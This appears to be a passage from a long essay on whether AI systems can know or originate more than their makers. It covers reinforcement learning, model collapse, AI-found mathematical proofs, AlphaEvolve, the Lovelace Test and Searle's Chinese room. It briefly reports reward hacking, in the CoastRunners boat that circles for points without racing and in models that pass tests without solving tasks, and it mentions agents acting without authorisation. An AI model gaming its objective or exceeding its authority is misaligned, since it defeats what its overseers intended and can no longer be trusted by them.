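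Researchers disagree about whether training can also teach a model to combine steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned separate functions but had never seen one applied to the result of another. Training with rewards taught them to combine the functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that such training helped a model progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if it had seen two-part examples first.

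Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Most of the decline came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

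The researchers then focused the training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, using a form of reward that makes wrong answers less likely even when no attempt is right. On a contest with 30 problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems. On the three other tests, it stayed level or rose by less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues used only models with about seven billion parameters.

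A little outside help had a larger effect. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of half a percentage point across five models. When they added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond each model's limit, and repeated this over three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The new ideas came partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can find them alone.

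On this evidence, training with rewards usually improves abilities a model already has, and under favourable conditions it adds new ones. Nearly all these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about longer training of the largest models, some of which have since produced new mathematical results.

Even if training did nothing but sharpening, that would not prove the data-limit view, because these studies compare a trained model with its base model rather than with people. An answer that the base model gives once in a thousand attempts might be one that nobody has ever written. The best argument for the view was that a machine could produce such an answer but could not tell it apart from the many false ones, which an automatic check can do.

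### Training on unchecked output

Training models on the output of earlier models can make them worse if nothing checks that output. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it produce new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

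Rare features of the original text disappear first. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of that text, a sample of 1,000 words will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the word, so later generations are very unlikely to get it back. This is expected from the data processing inequality, since each generation gets information about the world only through the previous one's text.

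Models can avoid collapse even without a check. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every generation's training data, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse if researchers added each generation's output to the original text instead of replacing it. These results don't explain how models could improve.

AlphaZero also learned entirely from its own output, but the rules of the game determined who won. Suppose a model solves certain problems 30 per cent of the time and writes 1,000 solutions. Training on all of them would keep its success rate at 30 per cent. If a perfect check removes the wrong solutions first, the model trains only on the 300 correct ones, which are better than its usual output.

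The harder a problem is for a model, the more reliable the check on its answers has to be. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty. If 300 of the model's 1,000 answers are right, the check keeps those 300 and 35 wrong ones, which may be good enough. If only 10 are right, it keeps those 10 and about 50 wrong ones.

### Which fields have a check

In Go, the rules settle every result. A proof checker such as Lean is almost as good, although it doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In programming, tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the task. Checks that look only at the final answer to a mathematics problem can also reward bad reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced this problem by rewarding correct intermediate steps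 as well.

Experiments are an excellent check in the natural sciences, but they are often slow and expensive. A drug trial can take years, so a system can't learn from a million of them. In economics and public policy, nobody can rerun a decade with a different tax rate. In history, the evidence that would settle a question may no longer exist.

In ethics, literature and much of law, people disagree about what a right answer is, so rewards have to come from human judgement or from a model that imitates it. That model may have learned from the same text as the model it is judging, in which case it will miss many of the same mistakes.

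Training on human judgements can still make a model somewhat better at a task than its judges, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. A diner can tell which of two soups is better without knowing how to make either. But if the judges consistently make the same mistake, such as preferring too much salt, training will reproduce that mistake in the model's work.

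## What AI systems have found that their makers did not know

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and that the researchers admitted their mistake.

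The data-limit view predicts this result, since a machine trained on the human record had searched that record and found something in it. Refuting the view requires a new result that passes an independent check, along with a count of the machine's failures. Within a year, mathematicians had results of this kind.

### Problems chosen in advance

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described each of its ten results as a solution to a long-standing open problem or substantial progress on one. Experts who went through the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

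The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders usually can't tell how much a result cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to supply this missing information. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved on his website in August 2026, aiming for the hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

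Each AI model could try each problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, none later than 2022, but it had no internet access or human help. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program then checked that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given, without extra assumptions.

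Only one of the five models, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved any problems, and it solved two. Epoch AI, which ran the test, then gave it more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps these extra attempts separate from the official score of 3 per cent. In the table, a network is a set of points with links between some of them.

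| Problem | What it asks, roughly | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two selections from a set of numbers have the same total, must its largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n*? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours to keep linked points different, if all its finite parts are very nearly two-colourable? | Not if they are near enough | 6 of 6 | $47 |
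| 126 | If we add up pairs from a large set of numbers, must many different primes divide the sums? | Yes, far more than anyone had proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occur in a certain problem about avoiding patterns in networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

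Besides these five problems, Epoch AI ran 172 attempts to completion on 56 others, and none succeeded. The official run cost roughly $10,000 per solution, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Lean rejected any output that did not prove the statement. No mathematician searched the output for something worth keeping, as the programmers in the Mind Matters note did with computer art.

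People supplied the questions, the tools and centuries of mathematics, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem is often a new arrangement of known ideas. They avoid saying how original Astra's solutions are. But nobody had a solution to any of the 68 problems when the test began, so Astra's makers can't have put one into the training data.

### The first serious problem

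The first problem in the table dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". A reader needs to know only addition to understand it.

There are 16 ways to select from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, counting the selection of none, and each gives a different total from 0 to 15. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 do not have this property because 1 + 2 = 3. Starting at 1 and doubling each time always works, but it makes the numbers large. With *n* numbers, the largest is half of 2^*n*.

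The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better. They also have 16 different totals, but the largest of them is 7 instead of 8. As a fraction of 2^4 = 16, that is about 0.44 instead of 0.5. Erdős conjectured that this fraction can never fall below some fixed positive number, however many numbers we use. In 1998 Tom Bohman got it down to about 0.22, which then remained the lowest known value.

Astra proved that there is no such floor. Whatever fraction someone names, 0.01 or a millionth, some set of numbers gets below it.

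The set may have to be very large, for a reason that is easy to see. If we have *n* numbers and none is larger than *N*, no total can be larger than *n* × *N*. All 2^*n* totals have to fit between 0 and that limit, so

*n* × *N* + 1 ≥ 2^*n*

and *N* can't be much less than 2^*n* divided by *n*. With a hundred numbers, the fraction is therefore at least about 0.01. Erdős and Leo Moser proved a stronger limit, which shrinks like one divided by the square root of *n*. Both limits leave room for the fraction to approach zero, but until 2026 nobody knew whether it does.

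Astra's proof builds a series of matrices (grids of numbers) and turns them into the required sets. In its present form, it doesn't show how large a set has to be to get below a given fraction, although Bloom thinks this could probably be fixed with a little more work. Bloom, who did not have the result before, has also found a more natural way to see the argument, in terms of regularly spaced points.

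Astra made a similar advance on the problem about primes, which asks how many different primes must divide the pair sums of *n* numbers. The numbers 1, 2 and 3, for example, have the pair sums 3, 4 and 5, whose prime divisors are 2, 3 and 5. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the minimum from 14 primes to 1,000. Across its four successful attempts, Astra found what appear to be three different proofs, all short and elementary.

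### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI judged significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

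OpenAI made the first withdrawals a day after releasing the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more and that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects there are more errors.

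About 42 per cent of the main results come with a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that no computer has checked. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results. For most of the manuscripts, it is therefore too early to say that the model found something its makers did not know, because the results may be wrong.

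Bloom's list lets outsiders partly check OpenAI's results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which keeps count, reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. It says that OpenAI's release solved many of them at once, and it links to the Lean proofs. Bloom fixed the list before the release, so OpenAI could not have selected the problems based on which ones its model solved. The company has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance its staff gave the model. Sutherland also wants it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

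Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model also found questions worth answering, which is a part of the work that Adamczewski and Bloom say their own test can't measure.

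Many of the papers are very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved. The colleague tried to follow the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Others can already use results they don't follow. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work, but he doubted that anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reported in late November that the proof was still unchecked.

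A computer can verify a proof that differs from the published one, as happened with OpenAI's most famous result of the autumn. On 8 September the company announced that the same model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the published paper don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two different proofs, in which case Lean checked only one.

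People had also been close to this result. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the day of OpenAI's announcement Tristan Buckmaster reported progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Until that dispute is settled, Navier–Stokes is a poor example of what a model can find by itself. On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. That claim is even weaker evidence, because the company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not published it.

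### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is in effect the claim that the prime numbers are spread out as evenly as they can be. It was the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

The Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof a day later. They ran it through several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages and two of them proved unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the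 part of Lean that does the checking is a small program that applies fixed logical rules and works nothing like a language model. This makes using one program to check another's work less circular than it may seem. A bug in one checker is also unlikely to appear in another that somebody wrote separately.

The remaining risk was that Alpöge and Claude had proved the wrong theorem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed the proof's final statement was the same as the one already in Lean's library. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

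Alpöge says he supplied the approach. Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting in 1969, but his method relied on calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge used a series of transformations instead, and he credits Claude with determining how long the series had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

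This is an unusually clear case of a machine exceeding its makers in knowledge, because one of them, a professional mathematician, took part in the work and chose the approach, yet could not explain the steps that completed it. It is less clearly a case of a machine working alone, since nobody knows whether Claude would have made any progress without his substitute for Stepanov's technique. For the same reason, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) probably goes too far in calling the proof the moment when AI overtook people in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking they do.

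The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. OpenAI's October release had included a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that proof used many things people had toyed with but had never had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built.

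Both remarks are a problem for the data-limit view. Its best argument, about Copernicus, was that a machine could not tell a true combination of old ideas from the false ones. In the case Keating describes, the materials were available to everyone, but people had not found the combination. Caraiani's point is true of nearly every theorem humans have proved since Euclid.

James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, was pleased that somebody had solved the problem but slightly dissatisfied because no person yet fully understands the proof. Someone who holds the data-limit view could say that a proof nobody understands isn't knowledge, but that would concede a lot, because the argument would then be about what people can understand rather than what the machine can find.

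### Programs that improve with a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms and works in a loop:

1. People write a program that does the job, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program that scores the result.
2. The system picks some earlier versions, mostly good ones, and gives them to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. The scoring program runs each new version.
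4. The better versions go back into the pool, and the loop starts again.

The language model can be wrong most of the time without spoiling the result, because bad changes get bad scores. The method is like Turing's random search, except that the model's guesses are much better than random ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, and the method students learn takes 64 multiplications for this size. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

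One multiplication saved sounds like very little. But a large matrix can be cut into 16 blocks, each block can be cut again, and the saving applies every time. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five rounds of cutting, the counts are

64^5 ≈ 1,074 million, 49^5 ≈ 282 million, 48^5 ≈ 255 million

so the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. That doesn't make it 10 per cent faster in practice, because complex numbers take more work to multiply and the method also involves many additions.

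The result appears to be the first method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications and also works on blocks. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs only 48, but it relies on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be used on blocks. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying it out.

The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. It also improved its makers' own systems. Google says that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity of Google's data centres, and that faster code it found cut the training time of the Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 1 per cent. Outsiders cannot check either figure.

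People decided throughout what to improve and how to score it, but nobody at Google knew the 48-step method beforehand. A programmer can write a test for a good algorithm without being able to write the algorithm itself.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A chess program can beat every human player without teaching people anything new about chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, had ideas that the best human players could learn.

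The researchers searched the network's internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples of it and checked whether that network got better at choosing moves in new positions. They rejected a concept as not new if patterns in human games could account for it about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

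Four top grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles that the researchers had chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, given as moves and variations with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

The experiment is ingenious, but it tested only four players. If practice made no difference and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The study makes it plausible that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that strong players lacked and can learn. Establishing this would take many more players, and few are that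 strong.

### When the check is slow or a matter of judgement

The strongest cases so far can all be checked quickly and reliably, but claims from the laboratory are harder to settle. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had given Claude some of what it "discovered", and finding out how much will require a careful look at the exchanges. Mathematicians had the same trouble with the ten Erdős problems in 2025, but Bloom could settle the matter by reading the old papers. Unpublished results that scientists type into a chatbot are much harder for an outsider to trace.

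AI companies also test how well their models can help build AI. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 about sixteenfold that November. This is a good test of performance because a program's speed is easy to measure. But Anthropic designed the test, ran it and reported the scores, and it had an interest in the result. Making an existing program faster is also only a narrow part of research.

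In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers and letting them investigate. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the experiments, but the original authors rejected both results. No program could have checked, while the agents worked, whether their results would persuade these experts. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and an author may be a strict judge of someone else's answer to his own question.

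OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it added that "people still set our research priorities". Setting priorities requires judging which questions will matter, and it can take years to find out whether that judgment was right. Bloom had to make such judgments when he picked his 68 problems, and he called his choice "very personal and subjective".

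## Whose achievement is it?

Someone can accept that Astra proved things nobody at OpenAI knew and still credit the people who built it. A harder proof would not change this person's mind, because the disagreement is about who originated the proofs. To make progress, we need to choose a standard for credit before looking at the results.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed such a standard. They complained that Turing's imitation game encourages trickery, because programmers who try to pass it end up writing shallow programs that fool the judges. The programmers know perfectly well how the trick works, so the new test depends on what they can explain. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it as three conditions:

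- The machine produces some output.
- It does so by a process it can repeat, so a fluke hardware error doesn't count.
- Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Almost any working computer meets the conditions about output and repetition, so whether a system passes depends on whether its designers can explain the output. Marks's dweebs fail because the researchers went back to their code and saw where the strategy had come from.

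Riedl objects that no machine could ever pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. He thinks this is true even of learning systems, because the designer can work out what data was needed to produce the output.

Astra proved that sets of numbers with distinct totals can get below any given fraction. It found a proof in two of its four attempts, so it can repeat the process. Whether OpenAI's engineers can explain the proof depends on what counts as an explanation. They can describe the training, and with the same random numbers they could repeat every multiplication that led to the proof. If that is enough, Astra fails the test, and Riedl is right that every other program would too.

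If an explanation has to cover why the parameters led Astra to those particular matrices, nobody has one, and Astra passes. But a badly trained network that mislabels images would also pass, since the three conditions don't require good output. The verdict could also change while the machine stayed the same. The network that added modulo 113 would have passed until Nanda and colleagues worked out its method, and failed afterwards. With people, we would still credit a mathematician with a proof even if a neuroscientist explained exactly how the mathematician had found it.

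In an interview with Marks, published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord resists the idea that a system passes just because it is a black box. He argues that AlphaGo doesn't count because Go is easy in principle, since a simple search with enough time would play it perfectly. He would take notice of a novel of the right sort, provided nobody had stored passages of it in the machine. His model is Flannery O'Connor, who could, in two or three sentences, make a reader feel what a character feels, which nobody has an algorithm for doing.

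People can't always meet this added condition either. The short program that tries every string of symbols in Lean would eventually find Astra's proof, but it would also find the Lean translation of every proof that a human mathematician has ever written. If the existence of such a search rules out origination, then no mathematician, including Euclid, has originated a proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. By that standard, a chatbot that does the same also originates things. Bringsjord presumably wants a higher standard, but he would have to set one that most people can still meet.

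### A test that machines can pass

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, does not depend on anyone's ignorance. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets any number of requirements in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee who knows the field can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is of the right type and meets every requirement, even if it is no better than what an unskilled person could produce.

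To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another in each round until the machine fails. If a machine first fails at 5, 8 and 11 requirements with three evaluators, its score is the average, 8. Riedl set no score at which a machine counts as intelligent.

In 2014 he wrote that no existing story generator could pass Lovelace 2.0. Astra, like many recent chatbots, can write the story about the cat in seconds. But the referee would have to veto the problem about sets of numbers, because an average person could not solve it. The test therefore excludes the best evidence that Astra exceeds its makers. It measures how well a machine performs on request, up to an amateur standard, but does not determine who deserves the credit.

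Other tests of output alone have the same gap. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell images by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, from human art. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they liked the AI-generated images about as much as the human ones. OpenAI had chosen which DALL-E 2 images to post online, so people had already done some of the selecting. But even with unselected images, the result would not show who originated them, just as a forgery can look identical to the original even though the forger did not originate the composition.

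### Does the credit go back to the programmers?

The case for crediting the programmers runs as follows.

1. A machine's abilities come from its program and its training.
2. People wrote the program and arranged the training.
3. Whoever gives something its abilities deserves the credit for what it does with them.
4. So those people deserve the credit for whatever the machine does.

Step 3 also applies to Tom Bohman, who held the record on the same problem before Astra. His teachers gave him many of his abilities, so by step 3 they should get the credit for his result. But they had teachers too, and all of these people inherited their brains from their parents. The credit eventually goes back to evolution, which is not a person, so either nobody has ever originated anything or step 3 is false.

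Turing himself compared building a child machine to evolution. In his plan, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. But he noted that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

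Someone who wants to credit the programmers can build on this difference. A machine's designers chose its features for a reason, whereas evolution involves no foresight and so deserves no credit for a person's work. This answers the part of the regress that ends in evolution, but not the part about teachers. Teachers also choose exercises to correct a pupil's weaknesses, and we still credit the pupil with what she discovers later.

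In practice, we assign credit for a result by how much of it the earlier person supplied. If a teacher dictates a proof to his pupil, the proof is his, but if he only taught her algebra and she finds the proof ten years later, it is hers. OpenAI's engineers are more like the algebra teacher, because they did not have the proof. They deserve the credit for building Astra, which may well be the greater achievement.

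The regress shows that having makers doesn't disqualify a machine from earning credit, but not that any machine has earned it. If a river floods and uncovers a Roman mosaic, neither the river nor whoever dug the channel upstream deserves credit for the find. Credit for a machine's result might go to its makers, to the machine or, as with the mosaic, to nobody.

### Purposes and understanding

The best reply to the regress is that people get their abilities from elsewhere but deserve credit for what they do with them, because they have purposes of their own and understand what they are doing. So a pupil, rather than her teacher, deserves the credit for her work. Erdős wanted to know whether the fraction could fall below every positive bound. He found the question interesting at 18, kept returning to it, and would have understood the answer. Astra worked on it because Bloom had put it on a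 list. On this view, if a machine has neither purposes nor understanding, it deserves no more credit than a pen does.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson took a similar view in a 1949 lecture that Turing quoted. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "know that it had written it". Turing foresaw that arguments about credit would lead back to this demand for consciousness. He added that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.

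The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that no program could supply the understanding. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room where he receives stories, and questions about them, in Chinese, which he can't read. One story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle follows a rule book in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what the stories are about.

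Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he doesn't have in the room, so it doesn't understand the story either. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say an adding machine "knows" how to add, and that the metaphor comes naturally because "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

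A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that this treats the man's own sense of not understanding as decisive, which people have to accept only if they already think of the mind as private experience. If a second system were running inside his head, he might not know whether it understood Chinese.

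The case is also hard to imagine properly. At one operation per second, a person working through Llama 3.1 405B by hand would need about 25,000 years for each token. Our intuitions about what someone would understand after a million years of this are weak evidence. Searle can reply, perhaps correctly, that the slowness doesn't affect his argument, but it doesn't affect his opponents' argument either.

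Even if Searle is right, the credit doesn't automatically go to the programmers. His argument applies to any program, including one that nobody wrote. Whoever wrote the rule book in his story presumably knew Chinese, so the answers depend on someone's understanding of the language. But nobody at OpenAI understood Astra's proof before Astra produced it. If programs understand nothing, the first person to understand the proof was its first careful reader, and the credit for finding it may belong to no one.

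Searle's argument also doesn't show that a machine can't exceed its programmers in the other two senses. He assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he can't use the room to show that a machine performs worse than people do. If someone passed in an unsolved mathematical problem in Chinese and a correct proof came out, a mathematician who reads Chinese could check it and learn something that nobody knew before, whether or not anyone in the room understood it. Similarly, a win by AlphaZero over a grandmaster would still count even if AlphaZero didn't know that it was playing chess.

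### Scoring without racing

Whether a machine has purposes of its own is harder to judge, because people set its objective but it may meet that objective in ways they never wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a clear case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers had used the score as the program's objective.

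The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

Clark and Amodei wanted the boat to finish the race, but the objective they gave it was the score, which they had assumed would reflect that aim. Samuel would have made a similar mistake if he had reversed the sign of his piece lead. They chose the objective, but the boat's circling did not serve their purpose.

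Training had raised the probability of actions that led to points. That is enough to explain the circling, so the behaviour doesn't show that the program had a purpose of its own. Samuel could have called the circling a subsidiary intention, one derived from an aim that people had specified, although here the people did not recognise their aim in the result.

A gap between origin and purpose is common in people too. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and those ancestors passed on an appetite for sex. Their descendants use contraception, and we don't conclude that their purposes belong to evolution. But people can also think about an appetite and decide against it, while nothing suggests that the CoastRunners program could have considered whether circling was worth doing. The ability to question a goal is probably a better test of whether it is someone's own than whether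 it came from outside.

In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted without authorisation. This is evidence against the claim that a machine does only what we want, but not against the claim that it executes its program.

### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. These categories let us sort results without first deciding who deserves the credit. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her definitions, which are summarized below.

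| Kind | What happens | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | Comparing an atom to a solar system | DALL-E 2's portrait of a shiba inu astronaut as a 16th-century oil painting |
| Exploratory | Someone finds out what an existing style or set of rules allows | A new chess opening | AlphaGo's move 37 |
| Transformational | Someone changes or drops one of the rules | Non-Euclidean geometry | None that people agree on |

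Classifying a result doesn't settle who should get the credit for it. The title of the picture of the dog in the spacesuit describes the unfamiliar combination so fully that the person who wrote the request may have supplied the idea, and DALL-E 2 may only have painted it.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 as exploratory because it followed the rules of Go. Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, calls the move "generative" but not original. AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices and Astra's sets of numbers also look exploratory, because in each case people had defined what would count as a solution and the machine found a new one.

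Transformational creativity comes closest to what critics of machines usually mean by origination. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes its deepest cases as thoughts the person could not have had before, given how she was thinking. The usual examples are Einstein's relativity and the move from an earth-centred to a sun-centred system.

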